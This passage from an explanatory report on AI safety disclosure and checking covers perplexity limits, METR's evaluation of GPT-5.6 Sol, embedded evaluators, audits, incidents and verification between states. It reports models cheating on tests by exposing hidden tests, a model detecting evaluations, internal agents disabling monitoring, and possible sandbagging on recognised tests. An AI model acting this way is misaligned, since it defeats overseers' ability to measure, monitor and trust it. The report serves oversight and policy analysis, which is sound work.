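Charnock and colleagues expect some companies to resist the full list, so they pick out four questions to start with. What bad behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond? How do its internal models differ from its public ones? What safeguards do the internal models have? How many of the changes to its training process does a human expert review? Outsiders would have learned more about Heron from an honest answer to the last question than from benchmark scores.

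### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published a measurement that its researchers use to track their own progress. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

The figures concern pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it text that it hasn't seen and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then calculate

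$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. $L$ is the log-perplexity, and perplexity itself is $e^L$. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, $L$ is about 1.04 and perplexity is about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain on average as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. A lower figure means better predictions.

OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code. The third column below assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

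| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | recent models | above 45% | "transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a model used on open mathematical problems | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
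| 0.68 to 0.70 | none reported | 50% to 51% | unknown |

Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be better at detecting when someone is testing them, which would make the tests less reliable. AI systems might make a series of major discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up.

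He therefore proposes that companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible condition is having a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once they met the condition, companies would agree on the next limit. He doesn't say where the first limit should be. He also wants companies to have shared standards for testing such models, and for attacking their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses one.

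OpenAI lists several problems with perplexity as a measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect progress made outside pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that greatly improved recent models.

Some text is impossible to predict, so $L$ can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if the floor is 0.4. A small improvement near the floor could therefore mean a large gain in ability, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit.

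According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of this progress and would give companies a reason to put more effort into the stages it doesn't measure.

Thezvi also doubts that falling perplexity caused the leap in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI tested on fairly little data.

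*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses a more basic problem. A model can become more accurate without its perplexity falling if it also becomes too confident. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 90%. Its $L$ is about 0.33. Another model is right 95% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its rare mistakes raise its $L$ to about 0.35, which makes the more accurate model look slightly worse.

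The figures still have some value because they show outsiders that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of this improvement to long-term research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because companies now gain so much from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity would be a reasonable early warning if companies published it alongside tests of finished models, but it would be a poor choice as the only limit.

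Microsoft soon published a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Few other companies could make this comparison. Microsoft suggested that others might compare prediction error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how they divide text into tokens, but they would still need to agree on which text to use.

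Anthropic had not published equivalent figures. It had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi suggests that securities law may have made it risky to publish new performance figures before December 14. This is plausible but unconfirmed.

### What public disclosure costs

The commercial cost of disclosure depends heavily on what a company reveals. A benchmark score does little to help rivals build a model, and OpenAI and Microsoft both judged the commercial risk of publishing their perplexity acceptable. But companies that disclose voluntarily are poor evidence of what disclosure would cost everyone, since a company that has fallen behind has more to lose by saying so. Investors and customers might leave it, even if its models were the safest. A rule that applied to every developer would at least stop companies from publishing only when they were ahead.

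Disclosure could also spur rivals. They probably learned more than a rough ranking from OpenAI's graph, because it showed that pretraining was producing large gains again after almost three years with few. A competitor that had been investing elsewhere might now change its plans. For the same reason, Charnock and colleagues would give the public only rough figures on computing power. Delaying publication reduces this danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a long delay can also undermine restraint. Microsoft responded publicly to OpenAI by publishing its own figure, but that doesn't reveal whether it changed its training plans.

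Panic and hype are harder to measure. Fist and colleagues worry that a frightened public could push politicians into crude measures, such as a recent proposal to ban AI data centres. They take this as a reason to prepare early and want more public disclosure. That seems right, because people who first learn of a danger through a disaster are unlikely to be calmer than people who have followed it for a year. Hype is the more likely problem with voluntary announcements. Pachocki's prediction of unknown transformative abilities is a warning, but it would also appeal to investors. Companies would find it harder to exaggerate if they had to report the same measurements every quarter, including the disappointing ones.

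Developers can also satisfy a disclosure rule with reports that contain little useful information. A California developer can comply by publishing a report that lists supported languages and summarizes the developer's own risk assessment, with some parts redacted. The developer must explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the unredacted text for five years. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but these requirements discourage lying more than vagueness.

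Charnock and colleagues add that companies may look less closely for problems if they have to publish what they find. For instance, a company that never tested whether Heron can fool its monitor could truthfully report no known weaknesses. To prevent this, a law would have to require companies to run the test as well as publish the result. The law could still let the company show the details only to an auditor and a regulator, while telling the public whether the monitor had failed.

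## How a disclosure can be checked

A developer that announces its monitor works has usually written the test, run it and picked the results to publish. It may also have a reason to distort them. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that each new capability can help to justify a funding round or a stock market listing, which gives companies a motive to overstate what their models can do. A company near a legal threshold has a motive to understate it, because a high score could trigger a government review and delay a launch. Hacking ability creates both motives, since customers will pay for it and officials worry about it.

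### When an honest measurement fails

An independent tester can fail to get a clear answer even if nobody lies. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR set more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it put code in an interim submission to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

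The time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. It is 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and more than 270 hours if METR counts them as successes.

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if evaluators exclude the attempts that involved cheating. None of these is obviously right, because nobody knows whether the model could have done the five tasks it cheated on honestly.

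METR called none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Without inventing anything, a company could have published 270 hours to impress investors or 11 hours to avoid regulation.

Models can also behave better when they notice a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this Anthropic model, released in 2025, showed that it suspected a test about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal processing linked to that suspicion, the model sometimes behaved worse, but still at least as well as its predecessors.

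METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour inside the company and reported it. If a later model were caught cheating less often, it might be behaving better or hiding its cheating better. Testers who receive only the finished model can't tell which, because they would need access to the developer's internal systems.

### What each check can miss

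| Check | What it can reveal | Who usually pays | How a developer can defeat it by omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | how a model behaves in chosen tests | the tester's funders, or a government | withhold a version of the model, or the context needed to interpret results |
| Embedded evaluators | training, internal use, disagreements among staff | the evaluator's funders, or the developer | keep certain files and people out of reach |
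| Audits | whether the company follows its own rules or a legal standard | the audited company | leave the danger out of the rules or the auditor's brief |
| Incident reports | failures that the company noticed | the company | avoid looking, or define "incident" narrowly |
| Penalties for false statements | claims that someone can disprove | the state or whoever sues | say less, or say it vaguely |
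| Whistleblower protection | what staff know | the employee, if protection fails | tell fewer staff |

METR raises its own money, including about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A developer therefore can't pressure it by threatening to stop paying, but could still threaten to stop sharing models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

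Secrets can also leak from outside testers. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds confidential material from several developers will keep attracting attackers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same.

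Both companies have since let evaluators in, on rather different terms. The two largest arrangements whose terms are public are these:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | November 16 |
| Team | six people | six people |
| Duration | ongoing | four months |
| Access | about the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
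| Off limits | customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | what OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance |
| Publication | no veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | redactions allowed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

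Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the Anthropic terms, which apply only to METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical part of an Anthropic risk report, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself described METR's assignment as less extensive than METR had proposed. Apollo has the clearest brief. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether the models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice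 the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least tell readers about the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This gap matters because an evaluator can request a document only if they know it exists, and colleagues often argue about a problem in messages before anyone writes a report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

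Thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks it may well meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but finds that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right based on the terms made public so far.

Even Anthropic's arrangement is small. The company compares it to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

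### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, which is close to what Amodei and Altman promised. Plant owners cover most of the cost through fees, but they can't choose the inspectors, end the arrangement after four months or decide which staff may talk. Whether a company can replace an inspector it dislikes matters more than who pays for the inspections.

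Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission, and paid $28 million. The commission had inspectors on site but had also relied on what the company told it.

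No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require embedded evaluators, testing and audits.

### Audits

An auditor needs a standard to check against. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR checked whether each major claim in an Anthropic risk report came with enough information, whether the reasoning supported it, and whether METR agreed with it. Anthropic had shared some evidence with METR but left it out of the report, and METR did not review whether that was appropriate. A careful review of everything in a report can therefore miss a misleading omission.

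Anthropic also partly controls when a review takes place. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy by the research centre GovAI, an outside party must review a report on a highly capable model if Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted".

The White House accord of September 2026 asks its six signatories to have an external auditor by the end of December. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company with weak controls can pass such an assessment if it follows them. The accord is also voluntary, so a signatory could break its promise by hiring a lenient auditor, or none, without breaking the law.

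Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits starting in 2028. California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors, which can help companies and officials find auditors but doesn't by itself require developers to hire one.

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect them. AI auditing has no equivalent board. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres to assess the government's hacking benchmark, and these centres would not have this conflict of interest.

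### Incident reports and false statements

Companies can report only the incidents they detect, so a low number of incidents may mean only that monitoring was off. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

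California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, partly for allegedly misleading the public about its safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says the company gave assurances of strict controls and constant oversight but missed or ignored warning signs. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

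The case shows how past disclosures can become useful. Charnock and colleagues argue that such disclosures create a record for checking a company's later claims. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the more than 80 losses of control cited in the complaint were cases OpenAI itself had reported to the attorney general's office. Suing over self-reported incidents gives companies a reason to investigate less, because they would then have fewer to report. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incidents themselves.

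The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Eighty violations would come to $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done. The state also wants the company to give up related profits and change how it works. Those demands would probably matter more.

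### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an omission long before an auditor does, but reporting it can be expensive. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out.

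No federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would do so. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still lists this protection among the laws Congress should pass. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has defrauded shareholders.

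California's SB 53 goes further, because it covers reports of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found the same danger while repairing a database might not qualify. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

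### Checks between states

A foreign government can't rely on any of these checks. It has no reason to trust an auditor chosen by an American AI company, and the American government would not let Chinese inspectors read OpenAI's training code.

Nuclear arms control offers a partial solution. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international experts developed instruments that would measure the plutonium in a container from behind a barrier and display only a red or green light. An inspector could confirm that the contents matched a declaration without learning a warhead's design. The governments never put the instruments into use.

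Researchers have proposed something similar for AI training, in roughly these steps:

1. As its chips train a model, state A regularly records the state of the computation and gives state B a fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint is a short number that would change if A altered the record, but from which B can't reconstruct it.
2. B later picks some stretches of the training run at random.
3. A computer in a sealed room, which both sides have inspected, repeats those stretches from A's records.
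4. The computer tells B only whether the results match the fingerprints and comply with the agreement.

If 2% of the stretches broke the rules and B checked 100 of them, it would have an 87% chance ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) of catching at least one violation. B would never see the training method. AI chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, so the computer has to tolerate small differences, and a clever cheat might hide something in them. Cryptographers can also prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, but such proofs take far too much computing power for an entire frontier training run.

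These methods can check the computing that a state declares, but not whether it declared everything. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that checking this would require governments to track chips from the factory, gather them in monitored data centres and guard the monitors against tampering. He thinks this is still feasible because few factories make advanced chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Smuggled chips and military sites are harder to check. A state might refuse to open its bases to inspection even if it had no secret data centre.

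If the two sides didn't trust the monitors, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but it would also stop all the useful work the chips were doing.

Barnett is more pessimistic about models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the leading open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary portable drive. A state that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove that it had done so.

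Capabilities are harder to verify than computing power. B could bring secret test questions to the sealed room and learn only the model's score, and the fingerprints could show that A had brought the model it trained. But A might have trained that model to do badly whenever it recognised a test.
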